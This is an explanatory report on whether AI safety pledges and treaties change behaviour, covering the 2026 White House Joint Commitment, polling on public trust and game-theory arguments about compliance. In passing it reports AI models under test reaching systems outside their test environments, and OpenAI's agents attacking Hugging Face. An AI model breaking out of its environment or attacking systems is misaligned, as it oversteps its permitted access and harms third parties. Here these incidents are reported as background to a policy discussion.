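# Public Scepticism Toward AI Safety Pledges and Treaties, and Whether Paper Commitments Have Any Effect

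## What counts as a pledge, a treaty and a binding rule

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is a short text on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. US President Donald Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed it at the White House on 29 September 2026. Its predecessors include the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) and the promises that the UK government and South Korea obtained from 16 companies at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Governments have also begun to discuss agreements with one another. Many citizens and experts doubt that any of these documents will change what a company or a state does. How far they are right depends partly on the facts and partly on which kind of document they have in mind and what they mean by saying it does nothing.

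Sundar Pichai signed the Joint Commitment for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump himself posted the document online, with one page of text and one of signatures. It is also called the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". That name can mislead, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks point out in *AISN #83* (2026), a newsletter of the non-profit Center for AI Safety.

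The text starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Four measures follow, and most of their wording appears in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026):

1. The company sets up "robust internal controls" that track what its models can do and how well aligned they are, both while it trains them and once they are in use (alignment is the match between what a model does and what its makers intend). The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
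2. An internal team has the authority to check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes a separate assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and sees to it that the company acts on them.

The accord's wording on hacking came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed, in the months before the signing, that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and they left open the possibility that the measures could become law.

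Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement contains no penalty and names nobody who could impose one. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the text states no consequence for a company that ignores it. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". He also called it "almost like a constitution", according to a Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post ran as *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, and said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

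Journalists used different verbs to describe what the document does. The Free Press Journal wrote that it "mandates" the four layers. The Reuters reporters used "asks", "urges" and "requests", and Mascellino wrote that companies "should" establish the layers. The softer verbs fit better, because a mandate needs someone with the authority to issue it, and here the companies committed themselves to the measures.

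Each company's outside auditor also reports only to a committee of that company's own board. Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of Congress from California, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects more broadly in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In a more favourable assessment for the libertarian Cato Institute, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the framework in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, in which an industry writes and polices its own rules.

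### Four kinds of document

The Joint Commitment is a voluntary commitment, or pledge, meaning a public promise by a company or government that carries no legal penalty of its own if broken. Conduct that breaks a pledge may also break a law. OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in July 2026, when its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The plaintiffs rely on a Californian statute against computer fraud, Duball reports, so their case does not depend on a pledge.

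A declaration here means a text in which governments set out shared aims without taking on legal duties toward one another. A recent example is the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, which the Dutch government published in November 2026. Leaders of nine states signed it, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, but not the United States or China. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, so it is also partly a company pledge.

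The verbs in the Paris text vary in strength. Developers "commit" to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models, and to set up a way to shut a model down. They only "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove safeguards from models. On incident reporting, the signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Even the strong verbs create no duty in international law, and the text lacks the usual features of a treaty, such as a ratification procedure, a date of entry into force and a body to hear complaints.

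The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever it is called. A treaty is legally binding even if no one can enforce it. Many treaties bind a state only after it has ratified them as well as signed them, and in many countries ratification requires a vote in parliament. Companies are not parties to treaties, so a treaty on frontier AI would place duties on governments and would usually bind a company such as OpenAI only through domestic rules that its government then made.

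Those rules are domestic law, which applies to companies whether or not they agreed to it and which courts or agencies can enforce with fines or orders. Laws differ in when they apply. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, told critics of the Joint Commitment that security laws would punish companies that neglected the problem. Safety advocates replied, according to The News International, that such laws apply only after the damage is done. A law requiring an audit before a model's release would apply earlier. Legislators have begun to move in that direction. In September 2026, the month of the White House signing, California became the first state to pass a law on audit standards.

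A document's legal force, which is weakest for pledges and strongest for statutes, often doesn't predict whether people comply with it. The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 was a legally binding treaty whose parties renounced war as an instrument of national policy. Japan, Italy and Germany were all parties, and by the end of 1939 each had invaded another country. By contrast, the Basel Committee, a body of central banks and bank supervisors, issues non-binding standards for how much capital banks must hold. Member countries have written these standards into their own banking rules, and banks there plan around them.

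So a rule can be binding in law without being binding in practice, and the reverse. It binds in law if the legal system treats a breach as a wrong. It binds in practice if the party keeps to it even when it would rather not. The reason might be fear of a fine, loss of customers, retaliation by another state, or conscience. Trump's phrase "morally binding" makes sense only as a claim about practice, a prediction that six competing companies will keep their word out of conscience and concern for their reputations, without a court to enforce it.

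### Compliance and effect

Testing such a prediction requires measuring both compliance and effect, which people easily confuse. A party complies when it does what it promised, whatever its reason. The effect is the difference between what the party did and what it would have done without the commitment.

Suppose a firm already runs 40 safety tests on every model before release, then signs a pledge to run 40 tests and carries on as before. It complies fully, but the pledge has no effect, and someone checking only for compliance would miss this. The table compares this firm (Firm A) with three other invented firms.

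| Firm | Tests it would have run without the pledge | Tests promised | Tests run | Complies? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 40 | Yes | 0 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 25 | No | +15 |
| C | 10 | 40 | 10 | No | 0 |
| D | 40 | 20 | 20 | Yes | −20 |

Firm B breaks its pledge, but the pledge still does the most good of any in the table, because the firm runs 15 tests it would otherwise have skipped. Firm C is the familiar case of an insincere pledge. Firm D's result could arise if legislators had been about to require 40 tests but dropped the bill once the firm volunteered 20. The firm keeps its pledge in full, but its models get half the testing they would have had without the pledge.

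Outsiders can judge compliance from the third and fourth columns if they can see what the firm does. Effect depends on the second column, which no one can observe because it describes what the firm would have done without signing. Researchers have to estimate it from the firm's conduct before it signed or from similar firms that did not sign. Both methods are vulnerable to the selection effect, the tendency of parties to sign what they already meant to do. If careful firms are more likely to sign, signatories will look safer than other firms even where the pledge changed nothing.

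Compliance with the White House accord may not show that the accord had any effect. Its provisions on internal controls and outside auditors resemble ones in state and federal draft rules, according to The News International, and California passed an audit law the same month. If all six companies have auditors in place by the end of 2027, they will have complied with the auditor provision. The accord might be the reason, but so might the California law or the pending bills, and companies whose models had just broken into other people's computers might have hired auditors anyway.

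Sometimes a pledge's wording suggests that it will have little effect. In the Paris text, developers undertake to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer could plausibly claim to have kept that promise without changing anything. Signatories of the same declaration also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. This promise repeats a legal duty if the standard is already mandatory, adds something if an authority recognises the standard but does not require it, and requires nothing until a standard exists. Treaty scholars use the term "depth" for how far a party would have to depart from what it would otherwise do in order to comply.

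### Three meanings of "little effect"

Someone who says that paper commitments have little effect may mean that parties break them (Firm C), that they require nothing new (Firm A), or that they stop something better from happening (Firm D). These complaints often appear in the same speech, but they partly conflict. A company has little reason to break a promise that requires nothing new of it, so the more pledges are empty, the fewer should turn out to be broken. And a pledge that stops a law has a large effect, though a bad one. Broken promises call for monitoring and penalties, and empty ones call for more demanding terms, but a critic who worries that a pledge will block legislation may prefer no pledge at all.

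Showing that a party has broken a commitment means comparing the text with the party's conduct. That requires a promise specific enough to break and some knowledge of what happens inside the company. Under the Joint Commitment, an outsider could probably establish whether Meta has a board committee for AI safety, but the text leaves Meta to judge whether its controls are "robust". Much of the best evidence on conduct comes from insiders and leaked documents. For instance, Duball summarises a *New York Times* report, based on OpenAI's internal emails, that staff concerns about security went unheeded months before the attack on Hugging Face. Those events happened before the signing, so they did not breach the accord, but a future breach might well come to light in the same way.

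A high rate of compliance shows that signatories kept their commitments, but one would expect near-perfect compliance even if the commitments required nothing new. Better evidence that a commitment had an effect is a practice that a company began soon after signing, that it had not already planned, and that comparable companies outside the agreement did not adopt. Drafts also help, since they can show whether the parties cut a demanding clause before they signed.

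The third charge is displacement, the weakening of demand for binding law because a voluntary measure already exists. Evidence for it would come mostly from legislatures, and would consist of bills that had the votes to pass until a pledge appeared, lawmakers who gave the pledge as their reason for dropping a bill, or lobbyists who cited it against one. Duball describes the Joint Commitment as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and on which Congress is at an impasse. The accord may have reduced the pressure on Congress to legislate, but if Congress was never going to pass a law, there was none to displace. Zuckerberg told reporters after the meeting that "this is a start", and the signatories wrote that the measures might eventually belong in law. The charge will look weak if those companies later back a bill that makes the four layers compulsory, and strong if they cite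 the accord as proof that no bill is needed.

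## What the public thinks of AI companies' promises and of international agreements

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies, and even more want mandatory safety standards for those companies. Support for international rules is also common but less strong, and it is lowest in China and the United States. Pollsters have mostly asked whom people trust and which rules they want. Few seem to have asked whether people expect a company to keep a particular pledge or a rival state to keep a treaty.

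### Trust in companies and in politicians

Quinnipiac University released a poll on AI the day after the White House signing. It had interviewed 1,202 US adults between 24 and 27 September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), so their answers were not a reaction to the Joint Commitment. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (45% had none at all and 29% had "not so much"), while 21% had some and 3% had a lot. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

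The two groups overlap heavily. Only 14% of adults did not support required standards, so at least 60% both distrusted the leaders and wanted the standards. But a large part of the 24% who had some trust in the leaders also wanted the standards (at least 10% of all adults), so distrust of the leaders can't explain all of the support.

Other pollsters have found similar levels of distrust with different questions. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reported on 23 September, nearly three in four Americans said that technology firms were not doing enough to prevent harm. That question was about what firms do, whereas Quinnipiac had asked about their leaders. Gallup (2026) asked about businesses in general, which would include a bank or a shop that uses AI, and found that 27% of Americans trusted them "a lot" or "some"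 to use it responsibly. That was down from 31% in 2025 but higher than in 2023 and 2024, so this kind of distrust predates the security incidents of summer 2026.

The public rates politicians little better. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said that neither party would do a good job. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. Yet about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). A Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*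 (2026), likewise found that most voters thought the administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough, and that most wanted the government to write new regulations.

People who want the state to regulate AI are often unimpressed by its current leaders. They may be thinking of agencies and experts when they answer surveys. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans who should determine the development of AI at expert level and beyond. International scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations took the top three places, and technology companies came fourth.

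### Required rules or voluntary ones

The AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group that presses for regulation of advanced AI but describes its research as independent, has most directly asked voters to choose between compulsory and voluntary measures. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. Asked how advanced models should be reviewed, 65% chose required government review before release, 22% chose voluntary review and 14% were not sure. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) contains the full wording.

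Some features of the questionnaire may have increased support for the required option. Respondents had just read two questions about government reviews, the first of which mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. These questions also included critics' arguments, such as red tape and too much government influence over private companies. The question on voluntary review, however, gave no arguments for either option, although the institute says that it mostly paired each option with its strongest objection. The question also offered no middle option, such as voluntary review that becomes compulsory for a company that declines it.

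Leaving out a middle option can make opinion look firmer than it is. In Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026), an Australian campaign document, 69% of Australians chose strict rules over minimal ones, but only after the researchers had removed a "balanced approach" from the list. The AI Policy Institute varied its own questions enough to show how far the result depends on the alternative:

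| What the AI Policy Institute asked | For more oversight | For the alternative, or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety measures, or no regulation of AI systems | 78% | 8% |
| More safety review, or more focus on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review before release, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
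| Government testing for national security risks (support or oppose) | 59% | 23% |

Every version of the question produced a majority for oversight, but its size varied by 19 points. Support for a temporary ban on systems more powerful than existing ones varied much more. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose the ban, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. Views also varied by age. Only 50% of voters under 35 preferred required review, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

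The direction of the result is probably right, because pollsters with less at stake have found it too. In a 2025 Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US organisation concerned with technological competition, Americans preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports the company's survey of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June. Of these, 89% supported making companies publish their safety tests, 89% supported independent review before a powerful system goes into use, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system.

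Verasight's figures look much higher than the AI Policy Institute's partly because the two pollsters offered different answer options. On publishing safety tests, Verasight's four answers ranged from strong support to strong opposition and add up to 100%, with nobody undecided. The AI Policy Institute let people say they were not sure. On mandatory safety testing before release, 71% of its respondents were in favour and 13% against. Excluding the undecided, support would be about 85%.

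Even so, most people do not want AI development to stop. Quinnipiac found 30% in favour of stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% in favour of slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

The AI Policy Institute's question is of limited use for judging pledges, mainly because its voluntary option let companies choose whether to have the government test their models, without promising anything. A respondent who rejected this might still see some value in a public promise to submit every model for testing. The question on company-led standards comes closer, because in that option companies "would develop and follow" their own standards and evaluate themselves. Voters preferred government-led standards by 62% to 24%, even though the wording implied that companies would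 comply with their own. Some voters may not have believed that they would. Others may have expected companies to set easy standards, which is an objection to how little the standards would require rather than to broken promises.

### An experiment in seven countries

A conjoint experiment is a survey that estimates how much each feature of a rule matters to people, which is hard to learn from ordinary polls because they cover one measure at a time. Respondents choose between two packages that differ in several features, which the researchers vary at random. The researchers then compare how often people pick packages with and without a given feature to estimate how much it changes their choices.

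Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. There were at least 2,000 respondents in each country. Each proposal for regulating AI had three features:

- its purpose, which was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI;
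- its authors, who were either government authorities or technology firms;
- its level, which was either national or international.

Respondents saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short account of the benefits and risks of AI in that field. They said which proposal in each pair they preferred and rated both from 1 to 7.

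A proposal's purpose mattered most. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They also preferred government authorities to technology firms and the international level to the national one, but only by about three points each.

Those figures include pairs in which both proposals had the same purpose, authors or level, so they understate how strongly people preferred one kind of proposal when the two differed. If the survey drew evenly from all the pairs it allowed, a 12-point gap means that people chose a proposal for safety over one for innovation about 60% of the time. The preferences for international and government proposals are also real, but slight. On the same assumption, people chose the international proposal over the national one about 53% of the time, and the government's over the firms' about as often.

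They also vary a good deal from country to country:

| Country | Preferred authors of the rules | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Technology firms, slightly | International |
| China | Government | National |
| Germany | Government | International |
| India | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Government | International |
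| United States | Government | No clear preference |

Only Germany and the United Kingdom match the overall result on both points. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in Brazil and South Africa are more open to private authority because their states are less equipped to govern complex technologies. They attribute the lack of enthusiasm for international rules in China and the United States to those countries being the leading AI powers. The preference for safety was more widespread, though modest in India and just short of statistical significance in China.

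Respondents' preferences also depended on how AI was being used. They wanted government rather than firms to write the rules for policing and warfare, but had no clear preference between the two for the workplace. Their preference for international rules was strongest for warfare. That may encourage anyone who wants a treaty on military AI, but the proposal specified only that it would regulate AI "at the international level", not which states would join, what they would give up or how anyone would check on them.

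Lundgren and Tallberg also found that, across the seven countries, people with more trust in technology firms were not significantly more or less likely to agree that AI requires regulation. This complicates the idea that people want regulation because they distrust companies. Trust in government made no significant difference either. People were more likely to agree if they saw AI as a high risk or knew more about it. Similarly, in Gallup's 2025 survey, 30% of those who favoured keeping safety rules trusted AI at least somewhat, compared with 56% of those who wanted development to go as fast as possible. That question was about AI's ability to make fair decisions, so it measured trust in the technology, not in its makers.

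Distrust of companies and support for rules therefore occur together in the population, but the distrust may not cause the support. Fear of the technology is a likelier cause. If so, more trustworthy companies might not reduce the demand for law very much. Still, even the less popular options, including proposals from technology firms, got average ratings above the midpoint of the 7-point scale. Most people seem to regard private rules as second best rather than reject written agreements in general.

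### Slowing down and staying ahead of China

American support for international cooperation depends heavily on which countries people have in mind and on the drawbacks of cooperating. The AI Policy Institute asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards for the most advanced AI, citing agreements on nuclear technology and aviation as models. It presented arguments for both sides, including the warning that adversaries like China would carry on without restrictions. Overall, 55% were in favour and 26% against. Independents were the most supportive, at 60% to 16%, while Republicans were in favour by 49% to 33%.

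This is a reasonable test of whether support survives an objection. It did, though it was ten points lower than support for required review at home. The result is weak evidence of support for a treaty with China, because the supporters' argument used the phrase "coordinating with allies", and a respondent could have pictured an agreement with Britain and Japan. The same sample supported restrictions on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries by 64% to 16%.

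Fox News (2026) got a more divided response when it asked 1,002 registered voters, between 15 and 18 May, to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently. Six in ten Democrats preferred to coordinate, six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently, and independents divided evenly. Republicans thus look mostly opposed to cooperation in this survey but mildly favourable in the AI Policy Institute's, which let them approve of shared standards without having to give up acting independently.

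The same thing happens with questions about the speed of AI development. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll from December 2025 in which eight in ten voters favoured careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China. A Politico poll in September 2026 showed more conflict. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump voters were particularly likely to prioritise the American lead.

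Opinion may have shifted in the nine months between the two polls, but the wording probably explains much of the difference. Fox's question mentioned China only as a reason for speed and gave no downside to caution, while Politico's presented falling behind as a possible result of caution. When pollsters ask about safety and competition with China separately, many people endorse both. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety before innovation and 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important. As Claims Journal notes, these answers don't show how people would rank safety against competition with China.

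Politico asked respondents about a slowdown that might let other countries overtake the United States. A treaty that also bound China would remove much of that risk if China complied. Someone could therefore oppose a unilateral slowdown but support a joint one, so the Politico result is not evidence of opposition to international agreements in general. It suggests that many Americans would first want to know whether the other side would slow down too.

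*Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China on trust in the bodies involved in governing AI. Respondents in each country trusted their own government most and the rival country's government least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between. This is consistent with Americans' poor ratings of Trump and both parties on AI, because Li compared governments with other institutions, and a government can rank first even if people have little trust in it.

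Li also found that people who thought AI beneficial to society and people who supported international cooperation had more trust in a broad set of actors, including rivals. Similarly, in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, respondents who favoured international cooperation even if it meant giving up some national sovereignty had a stronger preference for international rules on AI. Neither finding shows whether learning about the benefits of cooperation would make a hostile person more trusting. People who already view foreigners favourably may give warmer answers to all such questions.

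### Whether people expect promises to be kept

Distrust of a company is different from doubt that it will keep a given pledge. Someone may think that Meta's leaders care little about safety and still expect Meta to set up the board committee it promised at the White House, because a committee is easy to set up and failing to do so would be embarrassing. Another person might believe that a chief executive is sincere but expect competition to push the company into breaking its pledges. Quinnipiac's 74% measures trust in the leaders, so it cannot show how many people expect companies to break the Joint Commitment.

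Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* comes closest to asking the public directly about pledges. Only 10% of the British public were confident in voluntary industry guidelines, while 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe. This closely matches the American results, and the question about guidelines concerns the voluntary measures themselves rather than the people behind them. But "confident" is ambiguous. Some people who lack confidence may expect companies to ignore the guidelines, as the invented Firm C ignored its pledge. Others may expect companies to follow guidelines that require too little, as Firm A did.

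A pollster could separate these worries by describing one provision, such as the outside audit in the Joint Commitment, and asking people whether the companies will carry it out and whether they would have done so without the pledge. Experiments are better than a single poll for testing whether news of a pledge makes people less keen on a law.

Findings about doubt towards a rival state need the same careful interpretation. Li measured trust in the American and Chinese governments as actors in AI governance, which is different from predicting how either would behave under a treaty. Trust in a country's products is even less relevant. Chen (2026), in *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*, describes a poll by the London consultancy Public First in which China's AI did better on perceived progress than on trust. A person might avoid a Chinese chatbot over privacy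 concerns and have no view on whether Beijing would honour a limit on training large models.

Low trust in a rival may also lead some people to oppose signing a treaty and others to insist on inspections. A useful survey question would name the countries, say what each had to do and describe how the others could check, since a respondent who expects China to break an unmonitored promise might expect it to keep a monitored one. Surveys could also ask people about their own government. Chinese and European negotiators would want to know whether Americans who doubt that China would keep an AI treaty are confident that the United States would.

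## The view that written commitments do not change behaviour

The strongest argument that pledges and treaties achieve nothing is that companies and states act in their own interests, and signing a document does not change those interests. A chief executive or a president may sign sincerely and still break the promise later, when keeping it would be worse for the company or country than breaking it.

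### The prisoner's dilemma

The argument is clearest in a simple model from game theory, the prisoner's dilemma. Two parties have agreed to hold back, for instance by testing powerful models for months before releasing them, or by not building a certain missile. Each then decides once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep the agreement or break it. Each number is the value a party places on an outcome, counting everything it cares about, including money, safety and conscience.

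| | B keeps the agreement | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A breaks it** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B keeps the agreement, A gets 5 points by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. A therefore does better by breaking it whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both break it and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by keeping it. Trust doesn't help, because A gains more from a breach (2 points instead of 1) when it is sure B will keep its word.

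Signing a document first does not change these choices unless it changes the payoffs. Whether it does is a question of fact, and in this example the change need not be large. If committing a breach reduced a party's payoff by more than 2 points, through fines, lost customers or shame, keeping the agreement would be its best choice whatever the other did. Parties that expect to deal with each other again may also avoid a breach for fear of losing the other's cooperation.

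Game theorists call a promise cheap talk if there is no penalty for making or breaking it. In the prisoner's dilemma, player A wants player B to hold back whether or not A plans to do the same, since B's restraint is worth 3 points to A if A keeps the agreement and 4 if A breaks it. A would therefore promise restraint in either case, so B learns nothing from the promise about what A will do.

Talk is informative when the speaker would lose by misleading the listener. Suppose that two AI companies want to report security incidents in the same format and don't mind which. If one announces which format it will use, it has no reason to lie, and the other has good reason to use the same one. This is a coordination game, and an unenforced agreement can solve it. A single document may involve both coordination games and prisoner's dilemmas. When the companies that signed the White House's Joint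 Commitment meet to agree on common standards, they may face something close to a coordination game. A promise to fix a serious fault before release looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that quietly breaks it gets to market sooner.

### Treaties between rivals

Sceptics about treaties reason similarly about states, which have no government above them to punish a breach. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, concluded that institutions have "minimal influence on state behavior". By institutions he meant the rules that states negotiate about how to cooperate and compete. Mearsheimer is a realist, which means he explains international politics mainly by the distribution of power. He assumes that no authority stands above states, that every state has some capacity to attack, that none can be certain of another's intentions, and that all want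 above all to survive and plan for it rationally. He argues that states therefore fear one another, rely on themselves and try to become stronger than their rivals.

Such states have two reasons to avoid agreements. The first is fear of cheating, which is strongest in military matters because a state that cheats might gain a decisive advantage before its victim could respond. The second is concern about relative gains, meaning how well a state does compared with its rival. If a state cared only about the gap between the two, it would value mutual restraint in the table (3 against 3) no more than mutual breach (1 against 1), and would have nothing to negotiate. Mearsheimer's states also want to be better off in absolute terms, but they care more about doing no worse than the other side.

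Mearsheimer accepts that rivals sometimes cooperate, and gives the superpowers' arms agreements as an example. He thinks such deals are possible when they roughly match the existing balance of power and address worries about cheating. The political scientist John Ruggie replied that American policymakers after the Second World War had institutional aims, including the United Nations and European unification, and that realists consistently opposed these aims. Their opposition seems odd if institutions make so little difference, although realists may have thought the institutions a waste of effort.

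Goldsmith and Posner (2005), in *The Limits of International Law*, argue more narrowly that international law matters but does not pull states to comply against their own interests. Two neighbours with no wish to invade each other would respect their border with or without a treaty. Other treaties help states coordinate, or spell out what each must do in return for the other's restraint, so their terms can matter a great deal even if legal force adds little. Goldsmith and Posner find it harder to explain why states use binding agreements than why they often use non-binding ones. One explanation they suggest is that other states learn more about a treaty's domestic support from a vote to ratify it than from a leader's signature, which is easier to obtain.

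In *Economic Foundations of International Law*, Posner and another law professor, Alan Sykes, later argued that international law must be self-enforcing, so states must believe that others will retaliate if they break an agreement. But expecting retaliation changes a state's payoffs, and a treaty that defines a breach can make retaliation easier to organise. *The Promise of International Law*, a more hopeful review of *The Limits of International Law* from within legal scholarship, finds no theoretical reason to think that international law is ineffective, whether a problem involves two states or many.

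### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray, in *House of Cards* (1992), argued that states can get arms control only when they do not need it. Hostility makes states want to limit each other's weapons, but it also makes them unwilling to give up weapons they might need. Once they become friendly, they can easily agree on limits, but the limits no longer matter much. Gray therefore called arms control "either impossible or unimportant", a phrase he took from George Will. *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (Payne, 2020) describes how Gray tested the idea against the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the American–Soviet talks on nuclear weapons.

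Gray thought the underlying problem was political motives, and that weapons got their significance from politics. His essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Arms Control Does Not Control Arms* (1993), begins in 455, when the Eastern Roman emperor Marcian banned arms exports to the barbarians. The ban probably inconvenienced the Huns, and Gray thought the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons was also no more than an inconvenience to a government determined to acquire them. Trachtenberg's *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) applies the paradox to the present. The United States does not need an arms treaty with Britain or France, he argues, and cannot get a useful one from Russia or China because they want to overturn the order it wants to preserve.

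Perkovich, in *No Losers*, replies that influence runs in both directions, since an attempt at restraint can improve political relations. He also describes the agreement to limit Iran's nuclear activities, which fits the paradox badly because the United States and Iran were plainly hostile when they joined it with other powers. Perkovich writes that Iran was complying when President Trump withdrew, and he believes that Iran would have stayed further from being able to build a weapon if the agreement had lasted. A follower of Gray could answer that hostility ended the agreement. That may be so, but an agreement that restrains a hostile state for a few years is neither impossible nor unimportant.

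The paradox also looks weaker if arms control means more than cuts in weapons. As Bauer notes, it includes exchanges of information and other confidence-building measures, which hostile states may want precisely because they are hostile. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their emergency hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Neither had anything to gain from misunderstanding the other in a crisis, so their situation was closer to a coordination game than to a prisoner's dilemma.

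Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, follows Gray but makes a different claim, that the United States keeps to the letter and even the "spirit" of its treaties while its adversaries ignore any treaty that becomes inconvenient. If she is right, written commitments do change what at least one party does, and her complaint is that they restrain the wrong one. Some of her evidence is weaker than it looks. She writes that the United States stopped testing nuclear warheads after President Clinton signed the treaty banning such tests, and that it has complied ever since although the Senate rejected the treaty. But the last American test took place in September 1992, four years before Clinton signed, so the treaty can't have started the halt, though it may have helped to prolong it. Perkovich is less flattering about the American record, writing that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements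 and the United States to withdraw from them.

### Why high compliance may mean little

An obvious objection to these sceptics is that states keep most of their treaties. By the mid-1990s some scholars were citing this record to argue that enforcement hardly mattered, and that most breaches came from unclear wording or a lack of capacity rather than a decision to cheat. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but rejected the conclusion that enforcement hardly mattered.

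"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" compares treaties to the music that school orchestras choose. A school board member visits two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and counts the mistakes at concerts. Both orchestras make few, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose what to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect everyone to break. A high rate of compliance might mean that states will keep any promise without enforcement, or that they make only promises that need none.

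To tell these apart, a researcher has to know the treaty's depth, or how much it really requires of states. Downs and his co-authors estimate depth from conditions at signing or from the trend before signing, and admit that either estimate is crude.

Downs and his co-authors then use a model of trade to show why depth matters. Two countries each begin with a tariff of 100% and agree to cut it. Each is tempted to raise its own tariff again while the other keeps to the deal, and as the agreed cut gets larger, this temptation grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. The only penalty is that the other country stops cooperating, either for a time or permanently. With the numbers they chose, the threat of two periods without cooperation can sustain a cut of 5%, but even the threat of never cooperating again cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Those percentages depend on the assumptions,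 but the general result is that deeper agreements need stronger penalties.

The history of arms control partly supports this view. The 1972 interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of land-based missile launchers at existing levels, including those the Soviet Union was already building. The treaty from the second round would have cut launchers but let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50% to 70%. A state could comply with terms like these and still carry out most of its plans.

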